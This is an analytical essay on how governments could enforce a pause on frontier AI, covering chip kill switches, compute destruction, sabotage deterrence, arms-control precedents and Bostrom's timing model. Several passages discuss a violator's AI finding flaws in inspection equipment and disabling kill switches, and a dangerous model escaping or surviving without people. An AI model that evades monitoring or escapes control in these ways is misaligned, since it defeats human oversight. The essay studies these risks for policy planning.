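In Gan's model, a state punishes a violation by resuming its own development. To be able to do this, it would have to keep chips, staff and a partly trained model ready, and its rival might mistake these preparations for an attempt to break the pause.

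The threat to restart development is also hard to believe when a race looks very dangerous, as in Gan's riskier scenario. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its enemies, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. Restarting would also end the pause for every country that had kept to it.

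A chip embargo is safer and easy to order. Astral Codex Ten observes that all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of new AI chips.

An embargo would leave the violator with the chips it already had. A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the number Plan A estimates, might not need another delivery before it finished. Scher and colleagues accept that existing chips make a quick breakout possible. They think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned both the chips and the factories. An embargo would then be a powerful threat, but hospitals and ministries would have lost the chips that run their models.

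The threat of a chip embargo deters less if the embargo is already partly in force. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so China would have less to lose by breaking the pause. Relaxing the controls during the pause would make the threat stronger, but it would also give China more chips to cheat with. If the United States were the violator, an embargo would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off a country they rely on for protection.

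Economic sanctions have the same problem of speed. Scher cites the UN sanctions on North Korea, which legally bind every member state. Many countries have violated them, although he thinks most have complied with the core aim of not helping to fund the nuclear programme. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions, so the Council could never punish either of them. They could still credibly threaten each other with tariffs, which they have imposed before, but the threat would matter little to a government that expected its new AI to protect it from the effects of any tariff.

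### Making progress reversible

If Plan A's deal collapsed, everyone could race with far more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts numbers on this. From the start of 2030, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take

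$\frac{365}{5^2} \approx 15 \text{ days in 2033, and } \frac{365}{5^4} \approx 0.6 \text{ days in 2040.}$

The plan's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so that both return to roughly where they started.

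The first option is to disable the state's chips electronically. New American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States, so either country could shut down the other's new chips by withholding the message. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which include some kind of kill switch. They assessed only whether such measures are technically feasible, not whether states would regard them as a violation of their sovereignty.

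Since a state might secretly disable the switch, Kokotajlo also proposes that each country build its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If Chinese troops advanced on an American site, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. He thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia. Other countries could also host the sites, and he expects some to volunteer because the data centres would bring them money and influence over AI.

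### Whether a state would accept a rival's switch

Suppose the benefits office that relies on AI summaries starts running them on chips that need an hourly message from Beijing to keep working. China could threaten to withhold the message during a trade dispute, and a broken cable could stop the payments by accident. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so any cable linking it to an American data centre would have to cross one of them.

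Kokotajlo replies that China would expect to lose its own data centres in return. He wants using the switch to harm the country that uses it so much that no country would do so over a tariff. This protects the benefits office reasonably well from deliberate misuse of the switch, provided the two countries depend on their data centres about equally. The less dependent country could threaten a shutdown more freely.

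American security officials would probably object to Plan A. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components could hide means of sabotage in data centres that are vital to national security, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Plan A would install such means of sabotage openly. It would also reverse the present pattern of building mostly in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

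States could protect some services from a shutdown. Under Plan A, each country would keep a reserve of chips that its rival could not destroy, equal to what it had before the deal. After a shutdown, a government could run its tax office and hospitals on this reserve. But if the world's compute had grown a hundredfold since the deal, the reserves would amount to about 1 percent of the total, so each country would have to decide in advance which services mattered most and keep older, smaller models ready for them.

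Banks might accept such an arrangement if regulators paid for the backup. Armed forces would almost certainly refuse to let an enemy switch off the systems that guide their defences, and would ask for an exemption. An exempt military data centre would then be the best place to hide a forbidden project. Friedman lists inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the bargaining questions that better verification can't settle.

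A compromise could put only the large research clusters under the rival's control. The chips that serve ministries would stay in the home country, behind low-bandwidth network links. This could work only until models can do AI research by themselves.

### Whether anyone would use it

Nuclear weapons keep the peace because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Forethought argues that the same fear would protect a state that breaks the pause, which makes the comparison with nuclear deterrence less reassuring than it sounds. If America broke the pause, China might leave American data centres alone for fear of losing its own.

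A simple calculation shows how this depends on timing. Suppose an unanswered breakout has a probability $p$ of destroying everything a government values. A mutual shutdown costs the government a share $L$ of what it values, and it prevents the disaster with probability $s$. The government should go ahead only if

$p > \frac{L}{L + s(1 - L)}$

If the data centres are worth 5 percent of everything the government stands to lose and a shutdown always works, a 5 percent risk is enough to justify shutting them down. If they are worth 40 percent and a shutdown works only half the time, the government should wait until it thinks the risk is above 57 percent.

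Forethought gives reasons to expect that a shutdown would cause heavy losses and might not work. The cheating country could copy its weights and new methods elsewhere before losing the buildings, and would start the next race ahead. By the later 2030s, robots could quickly rebuild chip factories and data centres, so a shutdown would have to include the factories and the robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind the United States. In the plan's figures for 2040, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but a mutual shutdown would leave it with a tenth as much.

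More countries would complicate the threat further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's, neither power alone could stop Europe from breaking the pause. China and Europe might also cheat together.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying data centres would do huge harm, but considers that an advantage because countries would do it only to prevent something worse. He expects them to respond to lesser dangers with ordinary pressure. For example, the United States might impose tariffs or export controls if a Chinese company were developing AI that learned on the job in a way that undermined existing safety methods.

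Kokotajlo also concedes that a government could break the pause without the others carrying out their threat. A new American president might announce that alignment had improved enough to build superintelligence safely. Other governments might doubt this, but not strongly enough to wreck the world economy to stop the project. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes the mutual threat in detail but barely explains how the two governments would make decisions. They would most need an agreed process in a case like this one.

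Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips at first and let methods improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, violators would still have to build data centres, which would give other countries time to react. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that a better method, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed.

### Sabotage and force

Some strategists think states could deter a breakout without a treaty. In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, describes it as the threat of preventive sabotage against any state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI.

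The argument for deterrence through sabotage is that a state that races ahead may lose control of its AI, which threatens everyone, or keep control and dominate the others. A rival that understands this has good reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly degrading training runs or physically damaging data centres. If every state knows that its rivals would do this, it gains little by racing.

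According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, supporters of deterrence by sabotage say it describes a situation that already exists and could serve as a basis for cooperation and verification. Critics at MIRI, RAND and the policy institute IAPS object that rivals may not detect a project in time, that nobody has defined which activity would justify sabotage, that an attack could escalate, and that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons.

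The first two objections matter most for a late pause. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a model that starts to redesign its successor looks no different from outside the building. Saboteurs also need access to the target's systems before the crisis, and a laboratory that protects its weights well against theft keeps many of them out too. Better security would slow a follower and help a pause last, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage.

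MIRI's draft treaty allows force under certain conditions. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. To take these actions, a state needs credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and except in emergencies it must try milder measures first.

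The attacking state must also say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not seek territory or a change of government, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action, but may do so afterwards, so a Chinese veto would not prevent an American strike. Similar agreements often leave these terms implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell them out so that every government knows the consequences of cheating.

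A threat to attack a state that breaks the pause would be believable if Washington and Beijing made it jointly against a weaker state. It would be much less believable if they made it against each other. China would have promised not to retaliate for an attack on its territory, and an American president would have to trust a nuclear-armed rival to keep that promise when relations were at their worst.

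### What arms control suggests

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during that decade, but only nine do today. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the treaty to an AI deal because the leading power accepted limits on itself to reach an agreement.

The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest on enforcement. The treaty let the strongest countries keep their nuclear weapons while they policed everyone else, but the countries most likely to break an AI pause are the strongest ones. Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons, while companies build most AI and can sell the most powerful models for ordinary work.

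Pressure on a state can last for years and still fail, as it has with North Korea. In 1993 international inspectors demanded access to sites where they suspected undeclared plutonium. The country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed have not made it disarm. Other governments had 13 years between the first clear warning and the test, but they might have only weeks to respond to a state that breaks an AI pause.

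With Iran, governments tried most of the responses on the list. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. After years of UN sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but the agreement broke down after the United States withdrew. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Two months after the strikes, Scher did not think anyone yet knew how effective they had been. Sabotage and bombing can at least destroy a centrifuge, which can't be copied and e-mailed to another site as an AI model can.

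The Soviet germ weapons programme is a better comparison for cheating by a great power. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, and secretly ran the largest such programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much more, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Other states responded mainly with diplomatic pressure.

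That case supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers and inspections. It also suggests that a nuclear power can cheat for almost two decades without much punishment. The world could tolerate the delay because germ weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, but a secret lead in AI might give a state one.

Kokotajlo prefers the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. The two governments distrusted each other, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs were in constant contact and settled problems as they arose. Hundreds of officials talking every day could deal with a suspicious data centre faster than a council that met after a complaint. But both sides in that alliance feared the German army, whereas a government that breaks a pause may no longer fear AI.

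### Responding late

MIRI's procedure could bring inspectors to a site about six days after a complaint if the Council agreed at once. That is within the roughly seven weeks a leader might have in Gan's example. But if compute grew as in Plan A, an explosion might take only 15 days in 2033, and six days would be a large part of that. By 2040, the explosion would be over before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint, so governments could use only the responses they had prepared in advance.

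Forethought suggests going further and letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation that makes the threat hard to believe. But if such a system watched 500 data centres and made one false accusation per million days of watching each site, it would still start a mistaken attack about every five and a half years. The proposal would also give an AI system the decision that Trump and Xi have just agreed to leave to humans.

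A state that broke the pause late could also use its own AI systems to search the inspectors' equipment for flaws. They could disable the kill switches on its chips and prepare to defend its data centres before anyone noticed. Forethought proposes that every country train its models to refuse such work, but the engineers who protect the equipment need to look for the same flaws.

A violator whose banks and ministries ran on AI would suffer badly if its data centres were shut down, which would make the threat of a shutdown stronger. But the violator would take that threat seriously only if the government making it could keep its own hospitals and tax offices running afterwards.

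## Whether to stop early or wait

The main reason to stop early is that most steps in enforcing a pause get harder with time. For example, a government that relies heavily on AI will hesitate to start a conflict over data centres. But a pause might last only a few years, and those years could be more useful later, when researchers have stronger models to study and the public can see the danger for itself.

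### What governments could not undo

Barnett describes 15 developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators learn to fool the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens violators |
| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; training works across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states |
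| Almost impossible | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute, or models become dangerous just by running for longer; someone trains a dangerous model; a dangerous model's weights get out; a model that can survive without people gets out |

These labels are judgements. Dependence probably belongs in the middle row because the Pentagon did remove one company's models, though it took more than six months.

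The bottom row combines two problems. Methods improve a little every month, and governments can compensate for a while by lowering the training threshold. Knowledge of those methods can't be withdrawn, but each month of delay adds only a month's progress. A dangerous model, however, can arrive in a single day, and lowering the threshold does nothing about a model that already exists. Preventing that model is therefore more urgent than stopping every improvement in methods, even though both are almost impossible to reverse.

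Barnett warns in his text that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, but in his table he describes the loss of chip tracking as difficult to reverse. The table may be closer to the truth, because hidden chips wear out, unlike stolen model weights.

The "reversible" label can also mislead. Barnett charts how the developments affect one another and marks eight of the other fourteen as possible direct causes of a dangerous model. Two of those eight, fooled monitoring and refused inspections, are in the top row. A president who refuses inspections can change his mind in a week, but that won't undo a model someone trained in the meantime.

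### Whether there would be a warning

Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise the last chance to act until it has passed. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

Barnett is right that there will be no clear signal that it is time to stop, but his argument doesn't show when to do it. Someone could have made the same argument in 2023, and a government that had stopped all development then would have held back for three years without knowing whether it needed to. The lack of a signal is a good reason to take steps that would be worthwhile even if they turned out to be early. It is a weaker reason for a ten-year halt, which would sacrifice a lot if it came too soon. Barnett's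 own recommendations don't include a halt.

One partial signal governments can watch is the share of research inside AI companies that AI does, which rose steeply at Anthropic in 2026. This trend can't show how many months remain, but a government that waits for certainty is ignoring it.

### The case for waiting

The idea of saving a pause for later is older than the current plans. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, reviewed a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Several participants preferred a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use up nearly all of their lead. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years. The difficulty, as the post noted, is that nobody may know when AI is about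 to become dangerous or how large the lead is.

An unofficial *Executive summary* of Plan A quotes it as saying that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Plan A cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. That example is more encouraging than Plan A suggests, since thirty years would be long enough for almost any pause. But a pause on AI may be harder to maintain, because nuclear warheads did not become several times cheaper to build each year, as AI systems of a given capability do.

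If a pause is likely to collapse, it makes sense to pause when the time would be most productive. Plan A would stop at the level of top human experts because AI systems could then do much of the alignment research. Researchers could also test their methods on systems close to the ones they are worried about, instead of guessing from weaker models.

Stopping so late leaves very little margin. In the paper's forecast for a world without a deal, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months. A pause at the level of top experts would therefore have to hold while any participant could reach superintelligence with about two months of unrestricted work.

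Political support is another reason to wait. A government that stops before anything has gone wrong may convince voters that pausing was pointless and make them less willing to try again. People who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come may also lose credibility. The company pauses of 2026 fit this pattern, because most of them followed incidents. But they lasted only weeks or months, and an incident serious enough to sustain a pause for years might do damage that a pause couldn't repair.

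### What delay costs people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most developed argument for a late, short pause. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from illnesses that a superintelligence might cure.

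He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately. Building it still raises average life expectancy if

$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$

or if $x$ is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

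Building it later may be safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after success (1/1400), $p_0$ the present risk of catastrophe, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The wait that gives the longest average life is

$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to several cases.

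| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Present risk 20 percent | Present risk 50 percent | Present risk 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk it can, and a longer wait adds little. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the survivors are not much safer.

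Bostrom then divides the wait into periods. Before AI with general human-level abilities exists, safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Once developers have such a system but have not yet released it widely, he expects a "safety windfall" as researchers study the system itself and use it in their work. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then return to the earlier pace and eventually slow further. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore comes after developers have built the system and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up development to reach the windfall sooner.

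He would also adjust the wait as evidence comes in. In one version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The developer releases it sooner if it keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can't easily distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

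The calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about whether future generations exist would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. When he posted the paper to an online forum, he asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and stressed that a full answer would have to include other considerations.

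The main problem for enforcement is that Bostrom's pause begins after someone has trained the dangerous model. In Barnett's terms, that is already too late for a pause on training alone. Bostrom acknowledges that his models treat timing as if someone could simply set it. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone, because this needs no inspectors and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that today's leads are a few months at most, so such a pause might end before the fastest part of the windfall does.

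Suppose governments can sustain only one four-year pause, and the risk of catastrophe without it is 50 percent. An early pause removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, which leaves 33 percent. A late pause removes half the risk in its first year and 10 percent of the remainder each year after that, which leaves 18 percent. If the early pause is sure to hold, and a late pause that fails achieves nothing, waiting is better only if the late pause is less than 46 percent likely to fail. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Bostrom's case depends on a late pause greatly reducing the risk early on, and Barnett's depends on how likely a late pause is to fail.

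The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger thezvi, Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. If he is right, a late pause could leave developers more confident without making their systems safer.

### The jump when a pause ends

A pause can make later progress more abrupt. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods while nobody trains new models, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once when the pause ends. Participants in the 2023 debate called this a compute overhang. They worried that one large jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress, because developers would have no chance to find and fix faults in models of intermediate strength.

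Suppose training stops for two years while the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year. By the end, the chips could do 11 times as much work and each operation would achieve nine times as much, which together is like having almost 100 times as much compute. If governments also cut research to a third of its old pace, the increase would be about 23-fold. If they froze the number of chips but left research alone, it would be ninefold, and if they did both, about twofold.

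The real jump would probably be smaller. Investors would buy fewer chips if no better models were coming, and customers would still need many of the chips to run existing models. A planned restart could raise the limit on training in steps over several years, so that nobody used the whole stock at once. The jump is most dangerous when a pause collapses, because nobody is then enforcing the steps.

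Plan A accepts this danger for the sake of safety research. It would slow the development of new methods but build huge numbers of chips, partly because a large model that writes out its reasoning in words is easier to check than a small one that reasons in numbers nobody can read. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". New methods would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, so a government that broke the deal could apply all the banned ones immediately. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to attempt this.

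How much a faster race matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one is hardly any worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosive acceleration and the risk was only 10 percent, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thinks building the data centres is a good idea only if growing quickly has large benefits, verification is reliable, and other countries really can destroy a violator's chips.

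Forethought's alternative, freezing chips first, would be easier to reverse. Governments could add chips later if they needed larger, more readable models, but undoing a chip build-up would mean persuading companies to destroy valuable data centres and factories. Forethought also suggests limiting what covert projects could gain from leaked methods by favouring methods that need a great deal of compute and designing software to run badly on anyone else's chips.

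A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar variant, which would restrict the supply of chips and tolerate slower progress in methods. The commenter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The variant would leave a much smaller jump than Plan A if the agreement collapsed, but it would allow one of the changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a long enough pause could end with dangerous AI running on ordinary home computers.

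### Plan A and Plan S

Plan A also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which the world shuts down frontier development altogether, and says this might be the better plan. In the version of Plan S it favors, governments stop making models more capable, spend several years deciding how to continue safely, and then resume.

According to the summary, Plan A and Plan S both start with a halt to all new training. Under Plan A, the halt is temporary. The United States and China declare their chips and negotiate, and training then resumes under joint inspection. Plan S keeps training stopped. The summary would favor Plan S if the agreement were likely to last and stronger models were likely to add more danger than help. It favors Plan A on the grounds that a long halt would probably break down or a covert project would outlast it.

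Supporters of Plan S have to explain what people would do with the extra time. One participant in the discussion wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could solve alignment. A Plan S author replied that this would almost certainly take more than 30 years to reach most people. He suggested other improvements, such as better public debate and monitoring that protects privacy, but a government could start on these without stopping AI.

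Soares prefers Plan S and doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, defends Plan A because he thinks even a partial or clumsy version would help. Governments could therefore start with the steps the plans share and choose between the plans later.

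Governments would not keep the choice between a halt and Plan A for long. A government that began with a halt and found it unnecessary could allow training again within days. If it began with Plan A and wanted to stop five years later, it would have to give up the income from a much larger AI industry, and stronger models would already exist. This favours beginning with a halt if governments can agree on one, but it does not settle how long the halt should last.

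### Preparing without stopping

Governments that are not ready to stop can still keep the option open. Barnett recommends measures that he thinks would cost relatively little today.

| Measure | How it would help a later pause | Main cost now |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips, and make new ones report their location | Inspectors would start with a register | Work for chipmakers; less privacy for owners |
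| Sell small users computing time instead of chips | Chips would stay in a few large buildings | Users would depend on a few cloud companies |
| Limit exports of chipmaking equipment | Inspectors would have fewer factories to watch | Lost sales and resentment abroad |
| Pay for monitoring devices and test them against attack | They would be ready when governments needed them | Research money |
| Make companies report abilities, incidents and stocks of chips | Officials might learn of a dangerous model before its release | Staff time; some loss of secrecy |
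| Exchange information with China about data centres and progress | Each side could judge how close the other was to danger | Some loss of military and commercial secrets |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally wants faster innovation, reached a similar position in August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They still want the US government to prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. If automated research passed an agreed danger threshold, they favour giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and spreading the benefits of existing AI.

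They set five conditions for any preparation. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the use of existing AI. It should be cheap, or useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create an authority that someone is likely to misuse. Their 23 recommendations include building government expertise and verification technology, diplomacy, and defences against AI-driven disruption.

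Their transparency proposals show how modest such steps can be. They want AI companies to publish more about how their models improve and how much of the research is automated, but only voluntarily. The law would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the rules that models are meant to follow. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. These assessments would cover models the public never sees, and a takeoff would probably begin with those models.

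Some preparations conflict with others. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power, while keeping cooperation possible. Tighter chip controls could help extend the lead but make cooperation harder. Barnett's proposal to rent out computing time would make chips easier to locate, but it would give more power to a few cloud companies, several of which develop AI themselves. He lists company influence and society's dependence among the obstacles to restraint, and his proposal could increase both. It might also fail the think tank's condition about misuse.

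A government could also misuse a chip register to cut off a university or newspaper it disliked, or to favour a politically connected company. Officials could reduce this danger by giving the register to an agency that can record chips but can't order anyone to switch them off. A later pause would then need a separate law, so it would take longer to start, but inspectors would already know where the chips were.

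The harder objection is that preparation may replace action. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end, because on every planned restart date people could decide it was still too soon. The same reasoning could keep a pause from starting. Officials would always have a reason to wait another year, because each year would bring slightly better devices, slightly clearer evidence and a next model slightly more useful for safety research. Companies could also cite the register and the reports as proof that the government had the problem under control.

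Preparation also does little about Barnett's two hardest problems. While governments count chips and test devices, researchers keep improving their methods and companies keep training stronger models. Reporting rules might reveal that a dangerous model was coming, but they would not prevent anyone from finishing it. A government that chose to prepare would therefore need to decide in advance which result would make it halt training, and have the legal power to do so before that model was complete.
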